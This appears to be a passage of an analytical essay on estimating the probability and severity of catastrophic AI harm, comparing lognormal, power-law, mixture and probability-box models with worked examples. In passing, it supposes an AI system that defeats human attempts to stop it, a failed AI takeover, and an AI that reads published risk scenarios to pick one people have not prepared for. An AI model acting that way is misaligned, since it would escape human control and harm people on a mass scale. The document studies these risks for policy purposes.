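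No data on damage support those parameters. Cebrian and colleagues say they chose them to "qualitatively resemble" earlier studies of reporting, and they don't estimate a tail index from any of those studies. They also tested the policies on about 152,000 toxic ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset. For this test they calculated damage as 500 times a conversation's highest toxicity score, which can't exceed 1. Damage was therefore limited to 500, whereas the top 1% of reports handled under the priority policy in the simulation had damage above 6,200, so the test provides no evidence for a Pareto tail. This isn't a serious problem for a paper about how regulators should prioritise, but it makes the paper unsuitable as a source for the tail index of AI harm.

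### Uncertainty about σ

The remaining argument applies however AI causes harm. An analyst who uses a lognormal has to choose σ, and that choice may be wrong. Averaging over the possible values of σ gives a heavier tail than using the middle value, because a larger σ raises the probability of extreme outcomes by much more than a smaller σ lowers it.

In the running example, σ is 2.8. Suppose the analyst instead thinks σ is equally likely to be 1.4, 2.8 or 4.2, while the median stays at 10,000 deaths. These values correspond to 90% intervals of 1,000 to 100,000 deaths, 100 to 1,000,000 and 10 to 10,000,000. The probability of more than 8 billion deaths, nearly everyone alive, is negligible with the smallest σ, about 6 in 10 million with the middle one and about 6 in 10,000 with the largest. The average is about 2 in 10,000, more than 300 times the original estimate. Almost all of that average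 comes from the largest σ, so halving the weight on 4.2 would roughly halve it.

Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, take this reasoning further. An estimate of σ has an error, the estimate of that error has its own error, and so on. In their simplest model, each layer of doubt multiplies σ by either 1 + ε or 1 − ε, with equal probability. They apply it to a normal distribution, which for a lognormal means the logarithm of severity. Five layers with errors of 10% multiply the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean by 2.7, and the chance of one more than five above by 146. In the running example, five standard deviations above the median is about 12 billion deaths. (The paper attributes these figures to errors of 1%, but a recalculation shows that they belong to 10%. With errors of 1%, the chance of exceeding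 five standard deviations rises by only about 16%.)

The result also depends on how the errors change from layer to layer. If they stay the same size forever, the variance becomes infinite, as *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012) explains. The effect is much milder if they shrink. Taleb and Cirillo find that when the first error is 20% and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance rises by only 23%, although the tails are still clearly thicker than a bell curve's.

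Uncertainty about σ produces a heavier kind of tail than a lognormal's only if σ can be arbitrarily large. If σ has just three possible values, the far tail is still that of a lognormal with σ = 4.2. If σ² follows an exponential distribution, severity has an exact power-law tail. Matching the expert's interval then gives a tail index of 0.5 and a one in 1,800 chance of more than 8 billion deaths.

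A more common choice is to give 1/σ² a gamma distribution. The logarithm of severity then follows a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. The more the analyst knows about σ, the higher the degrees of freedom, ν, and the closer the distribution of severity is to a lognormal. The last column below uses ν = 4, again matched to the expert's interval, which means being 90% sure that σ is between 1.4 and 5.1.

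| Deaths | σ = 2.8 | σ = 1.4, 2.8 or 4.2 | Student-t on the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 20 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 150 |
| 800 million | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 310 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 610 |

The Student-t version has a heavier tail than any power law. At high severities, its exceedance probability falls in proportion to (ln x)^(−ν). Going from 8 billion deaths to an impossible 8 trillion divides the probability by only about five, whereas a power law with α = 1 would divide it by a thousand. The distribution has an infinite mean and doesn't meet the condition for the generalised Pareto theorem.

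Weitzman argues that all mechanisms that fatten tails ultimately reflect the difficulty of estimating the probabilities of events far outside experience. Ordinary observations contain little information about extremes, so the analyst's initial assumptions still matter after Bayesian updating. But Weitzman also counts the lognormal as fat-tailed, so his argument is mainly against thin-tailed distributions such as the normal.

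### Assumed or observed?

A defender of the lognormal can reply that advocates of power laws have assumed these mechanisms for AI without observing them. None of the papers above measures how fast a harmful AI cascade spreads or identifies a control parameter near a threshold. A power law fits some records of wars and terrorist attacks, but those records don't include AI catastrophes.

Existing measurements of AI systems don't settle whether the harm they cause has a power-law tail. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 questions to 21 openly available language models and had other models score the severity of each error from 0 to 4, with human raters checking a sample. The best fit to the scores was a stretched exponential for thirteen models, a truncated power law for four and an ordinary exponential for four. Neither a lognormal nor a pure power law fit any model best. Because the scale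 stops at 4, the scores can't show how harm is distributed when it has no upper limit, and Wang doesn't convert them into deaths or money.

The study also shows that extrapolating from mild events can underestimate the number of severe ones. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, and the predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. According to Wang, hard questions raised the severity of errors across the board, an effect that couldn't be seen in the data from easy questions.

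*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to real model outputs, but it estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, not how much harm follows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents appear to be getting rarer relative to use while the largest losses appear to be growing, and says losses "could become heavy-tailed" if companies make little effort to control the worst risks. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there are too few catastrophic AI losses to estimate how likely extreme losses are to occur together, so insurers must rely on comparisons with events such as cloud outages.

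The lack of data is just as much a problem for the lognormal. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) model catastrophic AI losses as events that arrive at random, each with a severity drawn from a distribution. They point out that choosing the severity distribution requires some knowledge of what could go wrong. Their simplest version uses a thin-tailed exponential to simplify the mathematics.

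An expert who gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000,000 deaths may already have widened it to allow for not knowing σ, in which case adding uncertainty about σ counts the same doubt twice. Shrinking all three values of σ by about 9% corrects for this by making the mixture match the expert's interval exactly. The chance of more than 8 billion deaths then falls from about 2 in 10,000 to about 6 in 100,000. That is still about a hundred times the probability from the single lognormal, even though both distributions match the expert's interval.

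## The case for separate scenarios with their own weights

An analyst who widens σ or attaches a power-law tail is still describing one kind of event, an attack that sometimes turns out far worse than usual. Some people who worry about human extinction from AI expect it to come from something that has little in common with a bad cyberattack, such as an AI system that can defeat every human attempt to stop it. If they are right, neither a lognormal nor a power law fitted to cyberattacks can be used to estimate the probability of extinction, and the analyst should treat extinction as a separate scenario with its own probability. Combining that scenario with ordinary attacks gives a mixture, which is a weighted average of the scenarios' distributions.

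### Small outbreaks that reveal nothing about large ones

The computer worm from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose each infected computer infects an average of R = 1.5 others, in a network of a million computers where any computer can infect any other. About 42% of outbreaks die out early, and fewer than one in a million of those infect more than 100 computers. The other 58% take off and infect roughly 583,000 computers, with almost no outbreaks ending in between.

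In a network where R is only 0.63, no outbreak can take off. Its outbreaks have practically the same distribution of sizes as the ones that die out when R is 1.5. Someone with a record of only small outbreaks couldn't tell which of the two networks produced them, however long the record was and however well a curve fitted it. Predicting the large outbreaks would require knowing R.

AI disasters might follow this pattern if people can contain the harm from weaker systems but not from stronger ones. Incidents involving weaker systems would then be a poor guide to the harm from stronger ones. But the worm shows only that a gap between small and enormous events is possible. An AI takeover attempt that failed halfway, after killing hundreds of millions of people, would fall inside that gap.

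### A 239% chance of losing a tenth of humanity

A November 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum contrasted this view with a power law. Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, had argued for donating to AI policy groups. In the comments, Vasco Grilo, who has written several analyses of extinction risk for the forum, asked how likely extinction was in the next ten years. Dickens, who claims no expertise in AI, gave "off-the-cuff" estimates of a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years.

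Grilo's reply went as follows:

1. Multiplying the two numbers gives a 6% chance of extinction within ten years. (This assumes that the 30% applies however early superintelligent AI arrives, and that extinction follows quickly.)
2. Under a power law with a tail index of 1.60, which Grilo took from studies of battle deaths, a tenfold rise in severity multiplies the exceedance probability by 0.1^1.60, or 0.0251.
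3. Killing everyone is ten times as severe as killing a tenth of humanity. The chance of losing at least a tenth must therefore be 0.06 / 0.0251 = 2.39, or 239%.

Grilo argued that human extinction should be much less likely than the loss of a tenth of the population, and put its chance over a ten-year period below one in a million. He had also fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Extending that curve gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction would cause extinction before 2100.

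Dickens liked the model as a way of thinking but rejected its conclusion. Dickens thought it most likely that superintelligent AI "either kills 100% of people or it kills no people", in which case a power law doesn't apply. Power laws, in Dickens's view, suit mixed collections of events, such as mass deaths from all causes. Dickens gave a chance of about one in a thousand that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity in the next ten years, for example because a country had let an AI system control its nuclear weapons. Dickens had no general objection to heavy tails, and used very wide, fat-tailed ranges in the same post for the cost of making advanced AI safe.

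Grilo's calculation shows that a 6% chance of extinction is inconsistent with a power law for severity that has an index of 1.60 between the loss of a tenth of humanity and the loss of all of it. Under that power law, the chance of extinction can't be above 2.5%, even if the loss of a tenth is certain. Anyone who holds both assumptions has to give one up, but the calculation doesn't show which one is wrong.

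The figure of 239% also depends on a tail index of 1.60, which is probably wrong. *How bad could a war get?* reports the same average for battle deaths and calls it low, because most empirical power laws have values between 2 and 3. That range is typical of density exponents, which are larger than the tail index by one, so 1.60 is probably a density exponent and the tail index would be 0.60. A power law for wars quoted in *Can a war cause human extinction?* also implies a tail index of about 0.5 to 0.7. If the right index is 0.60, Grilo's method gives a 24% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, which is a valid probability.

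The conflict is then over smaller disasters. If the power law with an index of 0.60 holds down to a million deaths, a 6% chance of extinction in ten years implies about 13 AI disasters of at least that size in that time. Few people expect more than one a year. So Grilo's objection still holds after the correction, but only for someone who thinks that disasters with a million deaths belong on the same curve as human extinction, which Dickens denies.

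Dickens explained why the power law might not apply but offered little argument that AI really is all-or-nothing, which is a strong claim. As Grilo pointed out, losing at least a tenth of humanity includes losing everyone, so Dickens's probability for it must be about 6.1%, barely more than the 6% for extinction. These probabilities imply a local tail index of about 0.007 between 800 million and 8 billion deaths. Even a modest chance of partial disasters, such as a war that people win with enormous loss of life, would make the curve much steeper.

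Grilo's last argument was that even a power law usually overstates extinction risk, because real tails thin out faster as they approach the size of the population. Under a power law, an increase from 8 billion to 16 billion deaths is no less likely than one from 4 billion to 8 billion. Grilo saw this thinning in yearly conflict deaths, and *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo 2024) fits power laws to increasingly extreme parts of the record from 1400 to 2000. But the population limit doesn't have to thin the tail. A disaster that could kill 16 billion people would kill all 8 billion, so an analyst should count the probability beyond the limit as extinction instead of deleting it. Deleting it makes sense only if disasters tend to weaken as fewer people remain.

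Dickens also argued that even a reader who is 99% sure of Grilo's model should get most of the probability of extinction from other models. This argument doesn't require accepting the all-or-nothing view. If the reader gives 99% credence to Grilo's 0.004% and 1% to Dickens's 30%, and applies both to the period before 2100, the average is about 0.3%. That is 76 times Grilo's figure, and nearly all of it comes from Dickens's model. Grilo's model contributes more than half only if the credence in Dickens's is below about one in 7,500. A higher credence is easy to justify, but the argument would work equally well for any alarming theory that a reader can't dismiss with that much confidence.

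### What a weight of 1% does

For a mixture with one special scenario, the exceedance probability is

P(X > x) = (1 − w) × P(ordinary > x) + w × P(special > x),

where w is the weight of the special scenario, meaning its share of all the events that the analyst counts. If the special scenario kills everyone, P(special > x) is 1 for every x below the world population.

The previous section fitted several distributions to the running example, an expert's 90% interval of 100 to 1,000,000 deaths. In the last column below, each distribution has a 99% weight and a separate extinction scenario has the other 1%.

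| Distribution of ordinary events | 8 billion deaths, no special scenario | 8 billion deaths, 1% weight on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 2.8 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1.00% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.4, 2.8 or 4.2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.02% |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.06% |
| Student-t on the logarithm | 1 in 610 | 1.16% |

Adding the special scenario reduces the ratio of the highest probability to the lowest from almost 3,000 to 1.16. Once the analyst accepts a weight for that scenario much larger than the probability from either curve, the choice between a lognormal and a power law hardly matters for extinction.

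The chance of more than 8 billion deaths also depends on how the weight is spread across outcomes. Perrier's mixture spread the same 1% over many sizes of disaster, so with ξ = 1 that chance was only 1.8 in a million. Here it is 10,000 in a million, because the special scenario has only one outcome.

Adding the scenario to the single lognormal raises the expected number of deaths per event from 500,000 to about 80 million. Yet the expert might not notice any difference, because the chance of more than a million deaths rises only from 5% to just under 6%, and a slightly smaller σ would bring it back down. The expert's interval is compatible with any weight on the scenario up to 5%, because it leaves a 5% chance of more than a million deaths.

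A weight of 1% can mean that one event in a hundred kills everyone or, as in Dickens's argument about models, that the analyst gives 1% credence to a theory in which every such event kills everyone. Either way, the chance of extinction from the next event is 1%. Over a hundred events, it rises to 63% on the first reading but stays at 1% on the second, because a single event that people survive refutes the theory.

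On the first reading, the weight also depends on which events the analyst counts. If ordinary attacks happen at a rate λ₁ and the special scenario at a rate λ₂, then

w = λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

If ordinary attacks happen once in fifty years, a weight of 1% means that the special scenario happens about once in 5,000 years, or has a 2% chance in a century. Adding minor incidents to the list of attacks would lower this weight without changing the danger. An AI takeover doesn't have to be an unusually bad attack on infrastructure, so giving it its own yearly rate is usually clearer.

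### Finding scenarios that have never happened

An analyst can't give a weight to a scenario that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure, which they call dark speculation, for finding such scenarios. They compare AI with medicine, where a regulator worried that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, and mainly needs to know how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, the list of possible harms is incomplete.

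The model divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows" about. An event can move from unknown to imagined and from imagined to observed, but never back, because the model assumes that nobody forgets anything. If people just waited, they would eventually observe every event that has some chance of happening, but perhaps not for a very long time. The procedure is meant to move events into the imagined group before they happen.

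Giving separate scenarios their own weights is meant to counter what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of taking the worst past event as the worst possible one. That is a mistake even if the world doesn't change. If twenty events come independently from the same continuous distribution, the next one has a one in 21 chance of being worse than all of them, whatever the distribution. Carpenter and colleagues add that the distribution itself may shift over time, so that the worst events become worse or very bad ones become more common. AI could also create routes to disaster that no past event resembles.

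Each round of the procedure has five steps:

1. One team writes a detailed narrative of a catastrophe. It includes the people and AI systems involved, what they do and in what order.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for a living, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for kinds of events that have already happened.
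4. The first team combines the estimates for imagined and observed events into a total.
5. It publishes the narrative with the new estimates, and the next round begins.

The best narratives include a point where a different action would have prevented the loss. A government or company can then look for a way to bring about that action, even if nobody trusts the underwriters' numbers.

The more exactly a narrative specifies the date, place and sequence of events, the less likely it is to happen. The underwriters therefore have to price the class of events that the narrative represents, and decide how broad that class is. The classes mustn't overlap, or the total will count the same disaster twice.

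### Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart

A team that has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to think it is likely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the underwriters to work independently, so that they can treat a narrative with scepticism and give it a very low rate. In their model, this improves the estimate when the underwriters become more careful as the imagined disaster gets larger. They assume this extra care without presenting evidence for it, and underwriters have much less practice assessing the end of civilisation than fires and storms.

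If the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, speculation can make things worse. The model includes a case where one inflated estimate pushes the total above the level at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. A bad estimate is more likely to do this in early rounds, when there are few others to dilute it. An analyst who had never heard the story might have avoided the error.

Using many narratives can also inflate the total. Suppose the underwriters are reluctant to give any narrative a rate below one in 100,000 a year. A thousand separate narratives would then add up to a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, even if almost all of them were practically impossible. Keeping the writers and underwriters independent wouldn't prevent this, because the error comes from how people handle tiny probabilities.

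The precedent for the procedure comes from US terrorism insurance. The law behind the government's terrorism insurance programme, which runs until the end of 2027, requires the Treasury to collect data from insurers every year, according to a notice in the Federal Register. As part of this, insurers receive a description of a new imaginary attack each year and estimate what they would lose. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) announces the latest scenario.

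This shows that a government can get companies to put a price on events that have never happened. But Carpenter and colleagues note that insurers mainly estimate losses in the exercise. They can base these estimates on the buildings and workers they cover near an imaginary attack. A mixture also requires the probability of the attack, and the exercise sets no precedent for estimating that.

### Adding up the scenarios

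To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues use a compound Poisson process, in which losses of varying size arrive at random at a steady rate. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is one event's loss. (Their full model also has a slowly changing component, which the procedure ignores.) When an analyst adds independent processes of this kind together, the result is another compound Poisson process. Its rate is the sum of the separate rates. Its severity distribution is a mixture in which each kind of event has a weight proportional to its rate, as in the formula for w above.

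The expected yearly loss from a kind of event is its rate λ times its average severity ξ. The estimate of total risk is therefore

expected yearly loss = sum of λ × ξ over observed kinds + sum of λ × ξ over imagined kinds.

The estimate leaves out unknown events, so it can still be too low after many rounds. In the running example, ordinary attacks cause 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year. A scenario that kills 8 billion people once in 5,000 years adds 1.6 million a year.

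By the same formula, if an analyst who doesn't speculate still has a probability π of noticing an imagined risk, that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. With π = 0.25, the shortfall for the scenario above would be 1.2 million deaths a year. But this shortfall is measured against the speculators' own estimate, not the true risk. If the speculators have set λ a hundred times too high, the formula will count the other analyst's lower estimate as an error even though it is closer to the truth. The model allows for mistakes in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero.

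The severities in ξ also need weights proportional to the rates, because using plain averages in the formula can overstate expected deaths. Suppose one narrative describes an event that kills 1,000 people once in ten years, and another describes one that kills 8 billion once in 10,000 years. Multiplying each rate by its own severity gives 100 and 800,000 expected deaths a year, an average of about 400,000 per narrative. Multiplying the plain average of the rates by the plain average of the severities gives about 200 million, which is 500 times too high. The error grows when the deadliest narratives have the lowest rates, which is the pattern sceptical underwriters are supposed to produce.

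Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much variance the unspeculative analyst misses. For each imagined risk it is

(1 − π) × λ × (σ_Z² + ξ²),

where σ_Z² is the variance of the loss from one event. This is useful only if that variance is finite, and a power law with a tail index of 2 or below has an infinite one. Grilo's index of 1.60 would leave the expected loss finite but not the variance, and an index of 0.60 would make both infinite. The proofs in the paper assume even more, namely that the losses have a moment-generating function, which no heavy-tailed distribution has. Taken literally, this excludes the lognormal as well, although the variance formula itself does hold for a lognormal.

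Limiting deaths to the world population makes every average finite, but it doesn't make estimates from data reliable. With an index of 1.60 and no limit, an analyst needs about 460 times as many events to reduce the error in the average loss by a factor of ten, compared with 100 times as many if the variance is finite. A scenario in which everyone dies avoids this problem because its severity is known and only its rate is uncertain.

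Assuming steady, independent arrivals is another simplification. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to a power grid can spread to other systems. They add that, unlike a storm or an earthquake, an AI system trying to cause harm could read the published narratives and choose a disaster that people hadn't imagined or prepared for. They suggest keeping some of the speculation private, which would make it harder for outsiders to check.

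### Where the weights come from

The probability of extinction depends almost entirely on the weight given to the extinction scenario, and very little on the choice of curve. Halving the weight halves the probability, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the weight. Forecasters disagree widely. On Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the community estimated a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity, with a range from 13% to 86%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 participants in a large forecasting tournament gave a probability of exactly zero for extinction from AI by 2100, which would mean leaving the scenario out altogether.

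Another way to set the weight is to look at how often similar events have happened. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects possible comparisons, including cases where one intelligent species drives another to extinction, and lists objections to them. One objection is that superhuman AI may differ in kind from any species, including humans. Supporters of a separate scenario cannot easily dismiss this, because they rely on a similar objection when they reject curves fitted to smaller harms. The case for a separate weight is stronger when the event is more unusual, but there is then less evidence for choosing that weight.

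Experience wouldn't help much either. If one attack in a hundred kills everyone, people would have to survive about 300 attacks before they could reject that weight at the usual 95% confidence level. At one attack every fifty years, this would take 15,000 years. Splitting the weight into stages can make part of it testable. Dickens's 6% combines a 20% chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years with a 30% chance that it kills everyone. By 2034 people will know whether superintelligent AI has arrived, but if it hasn't, the 30% will still be a guess.

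Supporters can reply that a single curve also contains a guess about extinction. In the running example, the lognormal gives extinction a probability of one in 1.7 million, a figure nobody chose. An explicit weight at least lets critics see the assumption and propose a different one. The right weight is still unclear, since 0.1% and 5% are both compatible with everything the expert said, and the resulting probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of about fifty.

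## The case against a single probability distribution

An analyst who can't decide whether extinction should have a weight of 0.1% or 5% could refuse to pick a number. Every curve in the previous sections assigns an exact probability to every death toll, including tolls that nobody has any evidence about. Some critics of AI risk estimates see this as false precision. They would replace the curve with upper and lower bounds, or have governments disregard the probabilities.

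### Randomness and ignorance

People who worry about AI often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, argues that probability is a poor way to answer such questions. It distinguishes randomness (which face of a die will come up) from ignorance (what is on the faces).

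Lohn accepts probabilities for ordinary cyber intrusions, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics, but ignorance dominates for existential risks from AI. Lohn considers a probability distribution better than a single number, but it imposes a structure "that is rarely justified", such as a bell curve. It also forces the weights of all the outcomes anyone has thought of to add up to one.

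Suppose a player has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The player's Belief in rolling a star, which measures how strongly the evidence supports that outcome, is 1/6, because one side in six certainly has a star. Its Plausibility, which measures how far the evidence leaves that outcome possible, is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable guess at the probability.

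Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, uses two measures called Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 100% minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the jury has 80% Belief in the suspect's guilt. The other 20% is ignorance rather than evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness tells the jury nothing.

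For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to one, and the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

Lohn applies this to a study in which people concerned about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. Two very different triplets give that probability.

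| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available is three to one against catastrophe. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which the expert means.

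The example depends on Lohn's formula for probability, which ignores I. Another common rule splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes and gives 0.499 for the second triplet instead of 0.25. Lohn's formula also gives strange results when evidence is thin. For an expert with a trace of evidence for catastrophe and none against, [0.001, 0, 0.999], it gives a probability of 1.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives 3% and 32%. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. The proposal is mainly meant to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, and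 Lohn doesn't claim that the numbers will be more accurate.

### Asteroids, AI and the missing reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to stop relying on these probabilities. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

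1. A forecaster can count similar past events. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. Human extinction from AI has no reference class, they argue. Extinct animals and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
2. A forecaster can deduce the probability from a reliable theory, but no such theory of AI exists.
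3. A forecaster can appeal to personal judgement. Without a reference class or a theory behind it, Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a guess.

Someone can accept part of this argument and still use subjective probabilities. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post by a writer who favours quantifying uncertainty, also argues that P(doom) differs in structure from the probability that a bridge collapses.

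Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how their frequency falls as size rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

An analyst who fits a severity curve to cyberattacks also extrapolates from many small events to a few enormous ones, but has no physical model to connect them. This problem affects the lognormal and the power law equally, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reference class can be more or less suitable, so the problem is worse at some severities than at others. An analyst could trust a fitted curve for the range of losses that companies have suffered but reject it at 800 million deaths.

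Their other objections are to forecasting in general, and would also apply to someone who gave a single probability instead of a distribution. One is that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which may bias surveys of researchers. Another is that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people whose freedom it restricts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't identify good forecasters of rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another does too but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that under a common scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher. But they assume that the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 forecasts are enough,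 or roughly a thousand if every event has a true probability below 1%. Their conclusion still holds for catastrophes, because nobody has a record of a thousand resolved forecasts about them.

Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. In December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February 2022, while commentators still disagreed, the forecast had risen to 70%, and Russia invaded two weeks later. This is decent evidence about forecasts of wars but much weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because countries have invaded each other many times and the forecasters learned the outcome within months.

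### A probability box for severity

Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, describe a way to keep the numbers without committing to one curve. A probability box, or p-box, consists of two curves that enclose every distribution the analyst won't rule out. For severity, these can be an upper and a lower exceedance curve:

lower(x) ≤ P(X > x) ≤ upper(x), for every death toll x.

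The lower curve is the Belief that an event kills more than x people, and the upper curve is the Plausibility. (Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as bounds on a probability when experts contradict each other.)

In the running example, an expert gives a 5% chance of fewer than 100 deaths and a 5% chance of more than a million. Suppose the analyst accepts those two numbers and otherwise assumes only that an event kills at least one person and at most everyone. An exceedance curve can never rise, so it can be anywhere from 95% to 5% between 100 and a million deaths, and anywhere from 5% to zero beyond a million.

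A second analyst is less sure of the expert's interval but is willing to assume a lognormal. They keep the median at 10,000 deaths and allow any σ from 1.4 to 4.2, the range used earlier for uncertainty about σ. At each death toll, the bounds are the highest and lowest probabilities these lognormals give.

| Deaths | Chance of more, any shape that fits the expert's interval | Chance of more, lognormal with σ from 1.4 to 4.2 |
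|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% to 95% | 71% to 95% |
| 100,000 | 5% to 95% | 5% to 29% |
| 1 million | 5% | 0.05% to 14% |
| 100 million | 0% to 5% | 0% to 1.4% |
| 8 billion | 0% to 5% | 0% to 0.06% |

(The zeros in the last column stand for probabilities below one in a billion.)

The power law with a tail index of 0.5 from the earlier section fits inside the lognormal box up to 8 billion deaths, so the second analyst doesn't have to choose between the two. To include the Student-t version, the analyst would have to raise the upper bound at 8 billion from 0.06% to 0.16%.

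Averaging over σ = 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 earlier gave a single probability of 8 billion deaths, one in 5,000. Ferson and colleagues object to this kind of averaging when the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Not knowing which model is right, they argue, doesn't mean that each model is right part of the time. A Bayesian can answer that the weights are degrees of confidence, not frequencies. That answer is reasonable if the analyst has grounds for the weights, but the equal weights used here were just an assumption.

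P-boxes can also allow for unknown dependence between the factors of a product. If two factors each have a 5% chance of being extreme, the chance that both are extreme is 0.25% if they are independent. If the analyst knows nothing about how they are related, it could be anything from 0% to 5%.

But a p-box can still be wrong if the expert is overconfident. Ferson and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside those ranges 20% to 45% of the time. If the real chance of more than a million deaths in the running example is 20%, the first analyst's upper bound at 8 billion deaths should also be 20%.

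### Making decisions with bounds

Governments still have to make choices, and Beard and colleagues argue that setting priorities and comparing risks require quantifying those risks. Hickman makes the same point about dividing resources between asteroids, climate change and AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" and help even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks what range they mean, and a commenter on their essay adds that the policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high. These are good replies to anyone who wants to do without numbers, because nobody can check that a policy suits a range of risks without stating the range.

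Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, including one in Hickman's post. In her example, someone puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million and the probability of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. The attack happens, and the person raises their estimate for extinction to one in a thousand. This breaks the rules of probability, because learning that a 1% event has happened can multiply another probability by at most a hundred, which here gives one in 10,000. If the person had only said "very unlikely" and then "less unlikely", nobody could have spotted the mistake.

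Still, a government can sometimes make trade-offs without a single distribution. In the first analyst's box, the average death toll per event is between about 50,000 and 400 million, so one event every fifty years means between 1,000 and 8 million expected deaths a year. A programme that prevents a tenth of them saves between 100 and 800,000 lives a year. If the government will pay up to $10 million to save a life, a programme that costs $500 million a year has to save 50 lives a year, so this one is worth funding everywhere in the box. This fits a point in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum's 2020 summary of a paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that quantifying a risk arguably matters only when it affects a decision.

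If the programme costs $100 billion a year, it has to save 10,000 lives to be worth funding, and the box doesn't determine whether it will. The single lognormal predicts 1,000 lives saved, which implies that the government should refuse, but that answer depends mostly on the lognormal's tail, which the expert never estimated.

Ferson and colleagues answer complaints about wide bounds by saying that if scientific knowledge is limited, a correct analysis has to show it. That answers the charge of vagueness, but the government still needs a rule for deciding whether to fund the $100 billion programme. It could act on the upper bound and pay, or wait until the lower bound justifies the cost. Lohn notes that high ignorance produces alarmingly high Plausibility, which may motivate "more aggressive policy action". Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same ignorance and put the burden of proof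 on people who want to restrict AI. They disagree about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, which can't be settled by choosing between a single distribution and a probability box.

The analyst can sometimes narrow the bounds by asking the expert another question. If the expert also puts the chance of more than 100 million deaths at 1%, the upper bound on the average toll falls from 400 million to about 85 million. This helps only if the expert has some basis for the 1%.

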